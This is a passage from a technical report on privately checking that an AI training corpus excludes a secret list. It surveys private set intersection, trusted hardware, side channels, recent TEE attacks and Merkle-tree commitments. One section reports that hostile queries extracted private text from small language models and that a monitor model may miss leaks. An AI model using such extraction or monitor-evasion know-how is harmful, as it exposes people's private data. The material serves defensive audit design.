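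The parties need general secure multiparty computation (MPC) to reveal only whether the intersection is empty. The comparison produces a match bit for each item on the list, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, but neither party can read these bits. The protocol splits each match bit into two random-looking bits, one for each party, which differ if the item matches and are equal if it doesn't. For example, a match might give the developer 0 and the auditor 1, and a non-match might give both of them 1.

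The parties then feed these shares into a circuit, a fixed sequence of simple logical steps, which works out whether any match bit is 1. For two bits x and y, the rule is

x OR y = x ⊕ y ⊕ xy,

where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ. Each party can do the ⊕ steps alone on its own shares. The product xy requires an exchange called **oblivious transfer**, in which one party offers two messages and the other receives one of them. The recipient learns nothing about the other message, and the sender does not learn which one the recipient took. The circuit repeats this until a single bit remains, and only then do the parties put their two shares together.

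A circuit can also apply a more complicated matching rule, such as a minimum share of matching word sequences, before it reveals the bit. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit warns that removing PSI's leakage with such added techniques often significantly reduces performance.

### Scrambling under someone else's key

Many fast PSI protocols are built on an **oblivious pseudorandom function** (OPRF). A pseudorandom function scrambles items with a secret key. The same item always gives the same output, but the output looks random to anyone without the key. *Communication Efficient Multiparty Private Set Intersection from Multi-Point Sequential OPRF* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines "oblivious" to mean that one party can have its items scrambled under another party's key without revealing the items or learning the key.

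The toy example needs only a small change to become an OPRF. Suppose the auditor's key is 5 and the developer wants its item 3 scrambled. The developer blinds the item by raising it to a random exponent, say 2, and sends 9. The auditor raises 9 to the fifth power and returns the remainder, 8. The developer removes the blinding by raising 8 to the sixth power, which leaves 13. This works because squaring and then taking the sixth power gives the twelfth power, which for every item in this example equals the item itself. The developer now has the remainder of 3⁵ without having seen the 5 or shown the auditor the 3.

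To compare two sets, the party with the key scrambles its own items and sends the results to the other party. The other party uses the exchange to have its own items scrambled with the same key, then looks for equal values. Each guess a party wants to test requires a request to the key's owner, who can count or limit the requests.

Newer OPRFs don't need a slow exponentiation for every item. *Faster Secure Comparisons with Offline Phase for Efficient Private Set Intersection* (Kerschbaum, Blass and Akhavan Mahdavi, 2022) reports that the most efficient protocols use a constant number of slow public-key operations, regardless of set size, and fast symmetric-key operations for the rest.

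### Why one bit is not cheap

Checking whether two sets are disjoint takes much more communication than checking whether they are identical, even when neither side cares about privacy. To check whether the sets are identical, the parties only need to compare a short hash of each, whatever the sets' size. For disjointness, Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger proved that if each party holds a subset of the same n possible items, then in the worst case they must exchange a number of bits proportional to n to decide reliably whether the subsets overlap. This holds even for randomized methods that tolerate occasional errors. Roughly speaking, the reason is that two sets that share a single item look almost the same as two sets that share none, and the shared item could be anywhere.

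When one set is much smaller than the other, the bound depends on the smaller one. If an auditor's list of 100,000 items did not need to be secret, the auditor could send a 64-bit hash of each item, 800 kilobytes in all, and the developer could look them up. Keeping the list secret makes the size of the larger set matter too, because the developer has to include every item of its corpus in the computation. If the protocol could skip an item, the developer would learn that the item was not on the list.

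Keeping the sets private also requires sending more data. *CommonSense* (2025) presents a method for finding an intersection without privacy and cites a survey of private set intersection protocols, all of which send much more data than that method.

Clever hashing cannot replace public-key cryptography either. Kerschbaum and colleagues prove this by using PSI to build oblivious transfer, which requires public-key operations. In oblivious transfer, Bob has two secret bits, and Alice wants to learn one of them without revealing which. She enters the set {0} if she wants his first bit and {1} if she wants his second. Bob's set contains 0 if his first bit is 1, and 2 otherwise. It also contains 1 if his second bit is 1, and 3 otherwise. The two sets overlap exactly when the bit Alice chose is 1. She needs to learn only whether they overlap, so even an exclusion check that reveals a single bit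 requires public-key operations.

### Measured costs

Recent experiments typically give each party 2²⁰ (about a million) items, and many involve more than two parties. *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function* (2026) reports a test with ten parties, up to eight of which could be malicious. The protocol took 8.8 seconds and 1.14 gigabytes of traffic, compared with 203 seconds and 4.5 gigabytes for an earlier one. With fifteen parties and at most one corrupt, it took 3.6 seconds and 527 megabytes. These times cover only the online phase, after any preparation that doesn't depend on the data. For fifteen semi-honest parties with sets of the same size, Feng and colleagues cut traffic by 74.8% compared with earlier protocols.

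For two parties, Kerschbaum and colleagues tested their protocol on sets of up to 16 million items each. The protocol does all the cryptography in an offline phase, which the parties can run before they have any data to compare. The online phase needs one multiplication and three additions per comparison. With 16 million items per party, the online phase was between 2.4 and 3.5 times as fast as a widely used earlier protocol.

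A training corpus is far larger. Abadi notes that the computation in the fastest two-party protocols grows in proportion to the size of the sets, so the ten-party result gives a rough idea of how much computation a corpus would need. The table scales that result up to the 10 billion pieces in the earlier example and to the roughly 22 trillion overlapping 8-token sequences in K2-Horizon's training data.

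| Items per party | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million (measured) | 8.8 seconds | 1.14 gigabytes |
| 10 billion (scaled up) | 23 hours | 11 terabytes |
| 22 trillion (scaled up) | 5.9 years | 24 petabytes |

A protocol for two parties would take less computation than one for ten, and the work is easy to divide. The parties can sort their items into bins by hash value and compare only items in the same bin, so a thousand machines could each take a share. A large developer could therefore check whole documents, but checking every short sequence of words would be a major computing project.

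These figures assume that both sets are huge, but an auditor's list is usually small. That does not help most of the fast protocols. Kerschbaum and colleagues write that when the sets differ in size, the larger one accounts for most of the resources used, both in their own protocol and in those they compared it with. In the OPRF version, a developer with the key would scramble its 10 billion pieces once and send the results, which total 160 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. The auditor's 100,000 blinded requests and the replies would add only about 6 megabytes. If one processor core can do 20,000 exponentiations a second, the scrambling takes about 140 core-hours, or under two hours on 100 cores. For 22 trillion sequences, it would take about 35 core-years and produce 352 terabytes.

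Some protocols avoid sending the scrambled corpus. Hao Chen, Kim Laine and Peter Rindal showed in 2017 that the holder of a small set can encrypt its items and send them to the holder of a large set, who can compare them with its own without decrypting them. Comparing 5,000 items with 16 million took 36 seconds, after 71 seconds of preparation, and used only 12.5 megabytes of traffic. The developer still has to compute over its whole set, and a set of 10 billion would be more than 600 times as large as the one tested.

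Finding near-matches takes more computation than finding exact matches. Two almost identical items have completely different masked values, so comparing perceptual hashes, for example, requires a protocol that measures distance. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) presents one that treats items as points with up to 16 coordinates and matches points that are close enough. In one test at the largest size tried, 65,536 points on each side, it ran 50 and 145 times as fast as two earlier protocols. A corpus of 10 billion pieces is about 150,000 times larger, so for now private comparison at corpus scale is realistic only for exact matches.

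### What each security model guarantees

The resources a protocol needs also depend on whether it has to withstand only semi-honest parties or malicious ones too. A protocol is secure against semi-honest parties if a program given only one party's input and output could convincingly imitate everything that party saw. The party then can't have learned anything from the real messages beyond its output.

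A protocol is secure against malicious parties if a cheater can achieve nothing more than it could with a trusted referee. In Abadi's formal version, a cheater can't make the result wrong for the data entered or base its own input on the other party's. It can still do two things that a referee couldn't prevent either.

The definition lets a corrupt party see its result first and then stop the protocol before the other party gets one. A developer could learn that the two sets have something in common, stop, and falsely report a network failure. Some "fair" protocols give the result to both parties or to neither, but Abadi describes even the best of these as resource-intensive. In an audit, it would be simpler to let the auditor see the result first, or to treat an unfinished check as a failed one.

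The other is input substitution. Kerschbaum and colleagues state that security against malicious parties does not prevent it. A dishonest developer could enter a different corpus, or it could add guesses about the list to its set and see whether they match.

A general conversion can in principle make any semi-honest protocol secure against malicious parties, but Kerschbaum and colleagues warn that the result may be very inefficient. Protocols designed for malicious security are much more efficient. The ten-party protocol that took 8.8 seconds is secure against malicious parties, provided that the two parties in its central roles don't collude. Speed used to be the main reason to settle for semi-honest security, but it is now a weak reason at these sizes.

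### SecureDNA

The working system most similar to a private exclusion check screens orders for synthetic DNA. Some manufacturers of custom DNA check that laboratories' orders do not contain part of a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Customers want to keep their orders confidential, and a complete list of hazards is also sensitive. SecureDNA, which a Swiss-based foundation launched in late 2022, lets a manufacturer compare an order with the list while keeping both secret.

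The manufacturer's software cuts each order into overlapping windows as short as 30 DNA letters, much as a text check cuts documents into n-grams. It blinds each window and sends it to several **keyservers**, each of which holds a share of an OPRF key. A minimum number of keyservers must cooperate to scramble a window, and the shares of any smaller group reveal nothing about the key. Each keyserver applies its share to the blinded window, and the manufacturer's software combines the replies and removes the blinding. It then sends the scrambled windows to a database that holds the hazard list in the same scrambled form, and the database returns whether any of them match. Neither the keyservers nor the database receives the order in readable form.

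The system's developers tested it on 67 million letters of DNA that manufacturers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. The prototype used three small cloud servers as keyservers, and a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, could screen over 100 letters a second. To limit false alarms, the developers had removed from the list any window that also appears in harmless organisms. NIST, the US standards agency, has offered manufacturers monthly tests of screening accuracy since August 2025, with SecureDNA as one of its partners. Each test set has 1,000 sequences, including 200 known hazards and 200 known to be harmless.

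SecureDNA shows that this kind of comparison can run as an everyday service, but at a much smaller scale than a corpus would need. K2-Horizon's data contains 22 trillion word sequences, about 330,000 times the number of letters in that test. SecureDNA also reveals more than one bit, because it answers each order separately and, for publicly known hazards, lets the manufacturer see which part matched.

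*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) examines how well the design holds up in practice. It reports a flaw in how the system's computers identified themselves to each other, but no break in the cryptography. The manufacturer could verify the servers, but the servers could not reliably verify who was querying them. Under certain conditions, an attacker could use this to get around the query limits. Those limits matter because anyone who can make enough queries can test guesses about the list, however strong the encryption is. Version 1.1.0 of the software adopted the researchers' fix.

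When Sherman and colleagues reported the weakness, SecureDNA's team replied that keeping the list secret was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. The team cared most about adoption and keeping customers' orders secret. Sherman and colleagues disagreed, and noted that a much simpler design would be enough if the list didn't need to be secret. An auditor with an unpublished list would take part only if the list stayed secret. SecureDNA's record is therefore more reassuring for the developer in an exclusion check than for the auditor.

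### How long the secrets last

A private check has to protect both datasets for as long as they are sensitive. A set of held-out test questions may be obsolete in a few years, but a list of dangerous pathogen data could need protection for decades. Many PSI protocols, including the Diffie-Hellman version and SecureDNA's, depend on the discrete logarithm problem remaining hard. A sufficiently large quantum computer could solve it, and someone who had kept the messages could then decrypt them.

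The US National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries are already recording encrypted data to unlock later, according to Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026), in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, found that changing keys often and using larger ones are the strongest defences short of new cryptography, because both multiply the quantum computing needed to read the traffic.

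These defences protect a connection from outsiders, but in a private check the other party may also be an attacker, and it already receives the protocol's messages. If a developer kept the auditor's masked list, a breakthrough on discrete logarithms could let it work out the auditor's exponent and remove the mask, as the auditor did in the toy example, leaving the hashes of the items. The hashes would not reveal a long unpublished text, but the developer could test unlimited guesses against them, which is the weakness that PSI is meant to remove.

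Blinded requests are safer than masked sets. When each request uses a fresh random exponent, the blinded item is equally likely to be any element of the group, so nobody can recover the original item from that message alone, even with unlimited computing power. The party that masks all its items with one fixed key therefore faces the greatest long-term risk.

There may be threats besides quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect the discrete logarithm problem or any PSI protocol. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different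 mathematics.

PSI can use lattices, which also underlie some of the post-quantum standards, instead of discrete logarithms. Kerschbaum and colleagues built one version of their offline phase on lattices, and other researchers have designed a lattice-based OPRF for DNA screening. Switching to lattices protects only future checks, because the other party already has the messages from earlier ones.

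## Comparing the two sets inside protected hardware

The cryptographic protocols keep both sets masked throughout. A trusted execution environment (TEE) instead decrypts both sets, and an ordinary program inside it compares them. This avoids most of the computation that PSI requires. If one processor core can look up 10 million hashes a second, it can check 10 billion pieces of a corpus against a list in about 17 minutes. Checking K2-Horizon's 22 trillion word sequences would take that core about 25 days, compared with about 35 core-years for PSI. The program can also apply a complicated matching rule without first turning it into a circuit.

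### From inspection to answer

The main TEEs for large jobs, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A comparison in one of them has five steps:

1. Both parties read the source code of the comparison program and of the operating system that comes with it, and compute a hash of the finished software.
2. The machine's operator starts the software. The processor computes its own hash of what it has loaded, called a **measurement**.
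3. Each party sends a fresh random number, or **nonce**, and receives an attestation. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write it as σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce). The party checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the hash with its own. The nonce shows that the attestation is new and not a recording of an old one.
4. Each party encrypts its data so that only the attested software can read it, and sends it.
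5. The program applies the matching rule and releases one bit.

A genuine attestation does not prove that the data will go to the machine it describes. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that the parties must also tie the encrypted connection to the attested environment. For example, the software can create a key pair inside the TEE and include the public key in the signed report.

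The evaluators in the Gemini pilot could not fully carry out the inspection in step 1. A program that only compares hashes is much shorter than one that runs a large model, but the parties still have to inspect an operating system too, and understand all the code they read. The technical primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) points out that a measurement identifies software without describing its behaviour. The processor will therefore attest accurately to a program even if it contains a backdoor that neither party noticed.

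### Whom each side has to trust

Asad and colleagues list what a user of SEV-SNP still has to trust. AMD must have built the chip without backdoors, kept its root keys secure and written firmware without exploitable flaws. Whoever houses the server must not physically attack the hardware. The program must also be sound. The user no longer has to trust the cloud company's staff, its other customers, or the **hypervisor**, the software that runs virtual machines on a server. Intel's TDX depends in the same way on Intel's supply chain and firmware, according to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026).

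Protected hardware requires a different kind of trust than PSI does. PSI depends on a mathematical problem staying hard. Anyone can study that problem, and a solution would break the protocol for all its users. With protected hardware, one person can compromise the guarantee on a single machine, possibly without either party to the check noticing.

The choice of host therefore affects how safe the auditor's list is. If the comparison runs in the developer's own data centre, the list's secrecy depends on the hardware being left alone by the developer, the very party that must not see the list. A neutral cloud company has less reason to tamper but the same opportunity. Asad and colleagues note that the company that owns the hardware usually also runs the hypervisor, so users trust it in one role and distrust it in the other.

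Even a sound TEE can't verify that it has received the right data. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), trusted computers can certify that an output came from running a certain program on a certain input. They can also show that data came from a particular source, but not that it is correct. A developer who loads the wrong corpus will still receive a genuine certificate, so input substitution is as much of a problem here as with PSI.

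### What memory accesses give away

Encryption hides the contents of memory, but the host may still be able to see which parts a program uses and when. Leaks through memory accesses, timing or power use are called **side channels**. *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives binary search as an example. The program looks at the middle of a sorted list, then at the middle of the correct half, and so on, so a host that sees which places it reads can follow the search to the item's position. If a program stops at the first match, its running time also shows roughly where in the corpus the match was.

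The published remedy is **data-independent access**, in which the program reads the same memory locations in the same order whatever the data contains. It can scan everything every time, or use oblivious RAM (ORAM), which shuffles and re-encrypts the data at each access. Duddu and He describe Carousel, a 2017 scanning method that answered about 3,700 queries a second against a dictionary of 67 million entries, faster than a leading form of ORAM on the same hardware.

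In an exclusion check, the program can read the corpus from beginning to end, so only the lookups in the list need protection. At Carousel's rate, one machine would need about a month for 10 billion lookups and about 190 years for 22 trillion. An auditor's list would probably be much shorter than 67 million entries, which would make it faster to scan, but the 17 minutes estimated above is clearly too low for a program that hides its memory accesses.

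Most users of TEEs lack such protection. According to *TDXRay* (2026), a study of side channels in Intel's TDX, most deployments exclude side channels from the threat model and leave them to application developers, who lack practical tools for finding leaks. AMD responded similarly when researchers extracted secrets by observing power use. It called the technique another way to exploit known weaknesses, pointed to a setting that restricts the hypervisor's access to power readings, and advised developers to write code whose timing and sequence of steps don't depend on secrets.

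### Testing membership without sending the item

Gyokuro, a system from ETH Zurich (Nakatsuka, Dutly and colleagues, 2026), removes the risk of side channels for one kind of query by keeping the secret item out of the TEE. It is designed to let people check that a public database includes an item without revealing which one. For example, someone who has bought a medicine could check that a public log contains its supply-chain record.

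When a supplier submits a record, the TEE returns a signed receipt with the current value of a counter. After collecting a batch of records, the TEE sends them to the database, adds them to a running hash, and increases the counter. An independent monitor downloads the whole database and computes its own running hash. The buyer later gets the receipt, perhaps from a code on the package, and asks the TEE for a signed counter value that corresponds to the monitor's hash. If that value is higher than the one on the receipt, the TEE has processed the batch and the monitor has the record. The buyer's request is the same for every medicine, so it doesn't reveal which one is being checked.

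The threat model assumes that the server, the database's host and the suppliers may be malicious, and that the monitor may be curious but reports honestly. It also assumes that the TEE runs its program correctly, but may leak any data it processes outside its cryptographic routines. In tests on AMD hardware in Microsoft's cloud, with a database of 3.3 million website certificates, a check took about 7 milliseconds, and each processor core handled about 1,400 requests a second. Neither figure depends on the size of the database.

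Gyokuro hides the item being checked, which corresponds to the auditor's list, but it would not hide a developer's secret corpus, because it requires a public database that a monitor can download in full. It can prove that an item is present but not that it is absent, because it starts from a receipt, and an item that nobody submitted has no receipt. Nakatsuka and colleagues say that the system does not support checking a file against a list of known malware, which is much closer to an exclusion check.

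### Attesting properties of a dataset

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) is designed to let a developer prove things about a dataset or a large generative model without handing it over. The developer runs an operation inside the TEE, which hashes the inputs and outputs and signs the hashes together with a measurement of the software. The prototype combines Intel TDX with an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) with its own protected mode.

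It can attest to three properties of a dataset:

- **Preprocessing:** a stated procedure turned this raw dataset into this processed one.
- **Attribute distribution:** a statistic, such as the distribution of word lengths, came from this dataset.
- **Measurement binding:** two different kinds of hash belong to the same dataset.

Other attestations cover the training, fine-tuning, evaluation and use of models.

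Two kinds of hash are necessary because a large dataset doesn't fit in protected memory. It stays on an ordinary disk, where the host could change a record after the TEE has hashed it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment of use. Training programs read records in random order, so the combined hash must not depend on the order. The system uses a **multiset hash**,

MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b),

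where h(b) is the hash of record b, M_b is the number of times b occurs, and the calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. Multiplication gives the same product in any order. Each record also carries its position number, so that the host can't secretly swap one record for another.

The overhead depends almost entirely on where the data is. Chantasantitam and colleagues calculated an attribute distribution for BookCorpus, a set of 74 million records of text from books:

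| Location of the data | Time without PAL\*M | Time with PAL\*M | Share of total due to PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected memory | 339.1 minutes | 339.2 minutes | 0.02% |
| Ordinary disk | 331.7 minutes | 577.0 minutes | 42.5% |

The shares for preprocessing were 0.44% and 37.6%. Hashing a record on disk took about 2.5 milliseconds, so 10 billion records would take about 290 core-days, or about three days on 100 cores. That would be practical for a large developer, particularly because one attestation covers all later uses of the same data.

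PAL\*M hides the corpus from the verifier, who receives only hashes and whatever results the developer agrees to share. None of its operations compares the dataset with another party's secret data, so it does not hide a list. Developers can add new properties by writing new scripts, but Chantasantitam and colleagues have not published a script for this comparison. They checked their protocol with an automated proof tool and found that the host can't forge an attestation if nobody uses side channels or physically attacks the hardware.

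### Comparing by meaning

String matching misses paraphrases, as the search for reworded test questions in Olmo 3's training data showed. A language model can recognise many of them, but running one under cryptography is extremely slow. Duddu and He cite a system based on secure multiparty computation that takes about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-weight model. In the benchmarks they cite for models inside TEEs, the slowdown is below 7%.

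Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, proposed that a model could act as the trusted referee. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. The model must retain nothing it reads, and the surrounding system must strictly control what goes in and out. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores its users' private data insecurely. The model reads the company's code and database, and the system lets it answer only YES or NO. In another, research groups submit lists of their current projects and learn only whether any of them are competing. This is like checking by meaning whether a training set excludes a secret list, except that the groups are looking for overlap between ideas.

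Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are heuristic, meaning they depend on how well the model works in practice rather than on a proof. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a simple puzzle, colouring a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. It judged 35% of 1,000 cases correctly and recognised 14% of the valid solutions. That model is now several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to current models. It more often wrote a correct program for checking the puzzle, which suggests using ordinary code for precisely defined comparisons.

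Duddu and He built the first working version, which they call a **trusted model environment** (TME). In the test most relevant here, several parties each submit a private set of texts and learn only which subjects all the sets share. The texts came from 250 Wikipedia summaries in 14 categories. The system uses three defences against leaks:

- Extra training makes the model less willing to repeat private text.
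- A second model, the monitor, checks each answer and has it rewritten if it reveals too much.
- Every answer takes the same time to produce, because the length of an answer could reveal how much the sets have in common.

Duddu and He measured accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect answer. They also counted how often hostile queries could extract private details:

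| Model | F1 without defences | F1 with defences | Leaks without defences | Leaks with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 100% | 2% |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.78 | 0.64 | 99% | 4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 49% | 3% |

The figures without defences show why a TEE alone isn't enough. The hardware kept the host out, but the model revealed private text to anyone who asked in the right way. An exclusion check could largely avoid this by permitting only YES or NO, as Shumailov and colleagues suggest, since a one-bit answer can't contain a quotation. The leak rates with defences may be too low. An automatic tool decided which details counted as private, so the rates exclude leaks of any details it missed. Another copy of the monitor's model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether an answer revealed something indirectly, and it may well miss the same leaks as the monitor.

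The model's judgment is a more serious problem for an exclusion check. An F1 score of 0.67 could mean that a third of the subjects the model lists are wrong and that it misses a third of the real ones. These were small models, and larger ones would probably do better, but no one has shown that a language model can reach the error rate needed to check billions of documents. Dishonest developers make the problem harder, because the parties must be able to inspect a model to attest it fully, and Shumailov and colleagues warn that anyone with a copy of a model can work out in advance which inputs will mislead it.

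The method is also slow. When the system searched a database without revealing which records it used, the model read every record for every query. This cut an observer's chance of identifying a relevant record from 63% to 5%. But each record took 2 to 3 seconds, and Duddu and He call more than 100,000 records prohibitive. When answering questions about documents in batches of eight, the fastest rate they report is about a quarter of a second per question. At that rate, one question about each of 10 billion pieces would take a single GPU about 80 years. A developer with thousands of GPUs could do it in weeks, but each question would have to include the whole list, and 100,000 items are far too many for one prompt. A model could realistically review a small number of candidates that a faster method had already found.

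### Where the hardware has failed

Since autumn 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the guarantees that all these designs depend on. KU Leuven (2025) announced Battering RAM, which affects servers with DDR4 memory, according to The Hacker News (2025). TEE.fail, which SecurityWeek's *Cloud Security* attributes to researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech, extended such attacks to the newer DDR5 memory. *StackWarp* (2026), from the German research centre CISPA, described another flaw, and Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, from ETH Zurich. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presented BadFuse, an attack on AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* page covers the three most recent attacks, DDRop, Skyfall and Mior.

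| Break | Made public | Hardware affected | Access required | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical | Protection of memory against tampering |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia GPUs | Physical | Secrecy and attestation |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Integrity: the host could run its own code inside |
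| Fabricked | April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Secrecy, integrity and attestation |
| BadFuse | May 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP, first generation | Control of the host's software | Attestation |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Host's software and brief physical access | Integrity: the processor could use outdated data |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Secrecy |
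| Mior | November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Host's software, including its start-up firmware | Secrecy, integrity and attestation |

If secrecy fails during an exclusion check, whoever runs the machine could see the list or the corpus. If integrity fails, the answer could be wrong. If attestation fails, both can happen, because the auditor might send the list to a program that only appears to be the agreed one, and that program could copy the list and report "nothing in common". The Hacker News (2025) reported that the TEE.fail attack extracted attestation keys from some fully updated machines, and that an attacker could use such keys to run AI workloads without protection while the workloads still passed Nvidia's attestation checks.

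When Nakatsuka and colleagues presented Gyokuro in March 2026, they wrote that most attacks on TEEs had targeted secrecy and few had targeted integrity. Fabricked, DDRop and Mior have since weakened the case for relying on integrity alone. All the breaks in the table affect AMD's SEV-SNP, and those that need no physical access affect only AMD. On this evidence, TDX in a neutral, well-guarded data centre would have been the safer choice.

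Chip makers treat physical attacks differently from flaws in their own firmware. Intel and AMD planned to publish security advisories on Battering RAM the day it became public, but AMD's threat model excludes physical attacks. Asad and colleagues argue that recent physical attacks confirm this boundary. AMD has still added a start-up check against one class of physical attack, and its attestations show whether the machine completed the check. The Hacker News (2026) reported that AMD was tracking StackWarp as a vulnerability.

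AMD lists fixes for Skyfall and Mior dated 12 August, three months before the attacks became public. But it planned to give server makers the complete firmware only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Customers have to wait for their server maker's update.

An auditor can normally refuse a machine that lacks a fix, because the attestation report includes the firmware version the machine is running. That information is no longer reliable on AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP processors. BadFuse recovers the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys, so an attacker can sign a report that lists the latest version for a machine running an old one.

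## Committing to the corpus and the list before the check

Neither PSI nor a TEE prevents input substitution. A developer that expects a check could remove the documents it is worried about from its corpus and put them back afterwards. An auditor could enter a list of, for example, passages from one newspaper's archive to find out whether the developer has copied the archive. The usual defence is for both sides to commit to their data beforehand, so that the check can reject any input that doesn't match the commitments.

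A developer that commits to its corpus before training, and before it knows anything about the list, can't adapt the corpus to the check, but one that commits the day before the check has had time to change it. The auditor should commit to the list before receiving any answer, so that it can't adjust the list in response. The two also have to agree on the matching rule before either commits, because a commitment to whole documents doesn't allow a short proof about 8-token sequences later.

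### How a Merkle tree proves that an item is absent

A single hash of the corpus would be a commitment, but the developer would have to show the auditor the whole corpus to prove anything about one item. A **Merkle tree** avoids this by hashing the items in pairs. Suppose the corpus consists of the numbers 12, 27, 45 and 81, in that order. H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two values.

1. The developer hashes each item: a = H(12), b = H(27), c = H(45) and d = H(81).
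2. It hashes the pairs: e = H(a ‖ b) and f = H(c ‖ d).
3. It hashes the two results to get the root, H(e ‖ f), and publishes only that.

To prove that 45 is in the corpus, the developer sends 45, d and e. The auditor hashes 45, combines the result with d to get f, combines e with f, and compares the outcome with the published root. Doubling the corpus adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a corpus of 10 billion items needs about 34 hashes.

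Now suppose the auditor asks about 30. In an ordered tree, 30 would have to be between 27 and 45. The developer sends 27 with a, and 45 with d. The auditor computes e from a and H(27), computes f from H(45) and d, and again compares the root. The calculation also shows that 27 is on the right of the first pair, in position 2, and 45 is on the left of the second pair, in position 3. There is no position between them, so 30 is absent.

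This proof works only if the items are in order. A dishonest developer could build the tree from 12, 27, 45 and 30, and the same proof would seem to show that 30 is absent. The auditor therefore needs some assurance that the developer built the tree correctly.

The proof also reveals that the corpus contains 27 and 45. If the tree held hashes of documents instead of numbers, the auditor would see only the neighbours' hashes, but it could test guesses against them. The auditor also had to name 30, which in an exclusion check means showing the developer an item from the secret list.

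### Commitments to the corpus

*PoT* (Proof of Training; Sun and Zhang, 2023) is an early proposal of this kind, designed for copyright disputes. A trainer commits to its training set and its model. A trusted verifier, such as a government agency, then checks proofs about the training and endorses the commitment. Copyright owners can then ask the trainer about individual works and check the replies against the endorsed commitment.

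Sun and Zhang tested the membership proofs on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. These are the results with the hash function SHA-256:

| Images queried | Hashes in the proof | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 absent from the training set | 7,163 | 53 milliseconds |
| 1,000 present in the training set | 246,158 | 17 seconds |

An absent image took about 7 hashes and a present one about 246. This is probably because the tree has one level for each of the 256 bits in a hash, and the path to a present image runs through every level, while the path to an absent one can stop at the first empty branch. This suits an exclusion check, in which nearly every item should be absent.

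In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) keep the neighbours secret as well. They want trainers to publish a commitment to their data with each model, so that a trainer could later prove, for example, that it had not used a particular copyrighted picture. Their tree gives each item a position, written as a string of bits. Suppose four items are at 0010, 0111, 1011 and 1100. The branch for positions that begin with 0 then holds only 0010 and 0111. To prove that nothing is at 0101, the trainer shows that this branch belongs to the committed tree and splits into only those two positions.

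The positions come from a **verifiable random function**, which scrambles each item with the trainer's secret key and lets the trainer prove the result is correct. It uses the same kind of exponentiation as the Diffie-Hellman version of PSI. Because the positions look random, they don't reveal which items are neighbours in the alphabet. Each item's hash also includes a random number, so an auditor who sees a neighbour's hash can't test guesses against it. A structure that proves presence or absence and reveals nothing else about its contents is called a **zero-knowledge set**.

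Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and proving or verifying one answer took tens of microseconds. Meiklejohn and colleagues ran out of memory for larger tests, but they expect the method to handle billions or tens of billions of entries with disk storage. At the same speed, one machine would need under three hours to commit to 10 billion entries and about eight months for K2-Horizon's 22 trillion word sequences. The proofs for a list of 100,000 items would take seconds.

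None of these proofs shows that the commitment is correct, or that it covers the data the model was trained on. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest training the model in a TEE, which could form the commitment and attest to it. Alternatively, a regulator could inspect the data, provided it would not collude with the trainer.

Both systems hide the corpus from the person asking, but they don't hide the query from the trainer. In Meiklejohn and colleagues' system, the trainer needs the queried item to compute its position. Sun and Zhang list a trainer who tries to learn about copyright owners' data as a threat, but their three-page paper does not explain how a query would stay hidden. This poses little risk to an illustrator asking about a published picture, but an auditor checking a list of hazardous data would reveal each item to the trainer by asking about it.

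### Commitments to the list

A master's thesis from Delft University of Technology reverses the roles. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, considers a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training a model on stolen customer records. To prove it, the bank would normally have to show the records to an auditor, which might itself breach European data protection law. The bank is in the position of the list's owner and the company in that of the developer, while the auditor is a third party who should see neither dataset. The check has four steps:

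1. The bank computes a short key from each of its records and publishes a commitment to the set of keys.
2. Before training, the company computes a key from each of its training samples in the same way and publishes all the keys.
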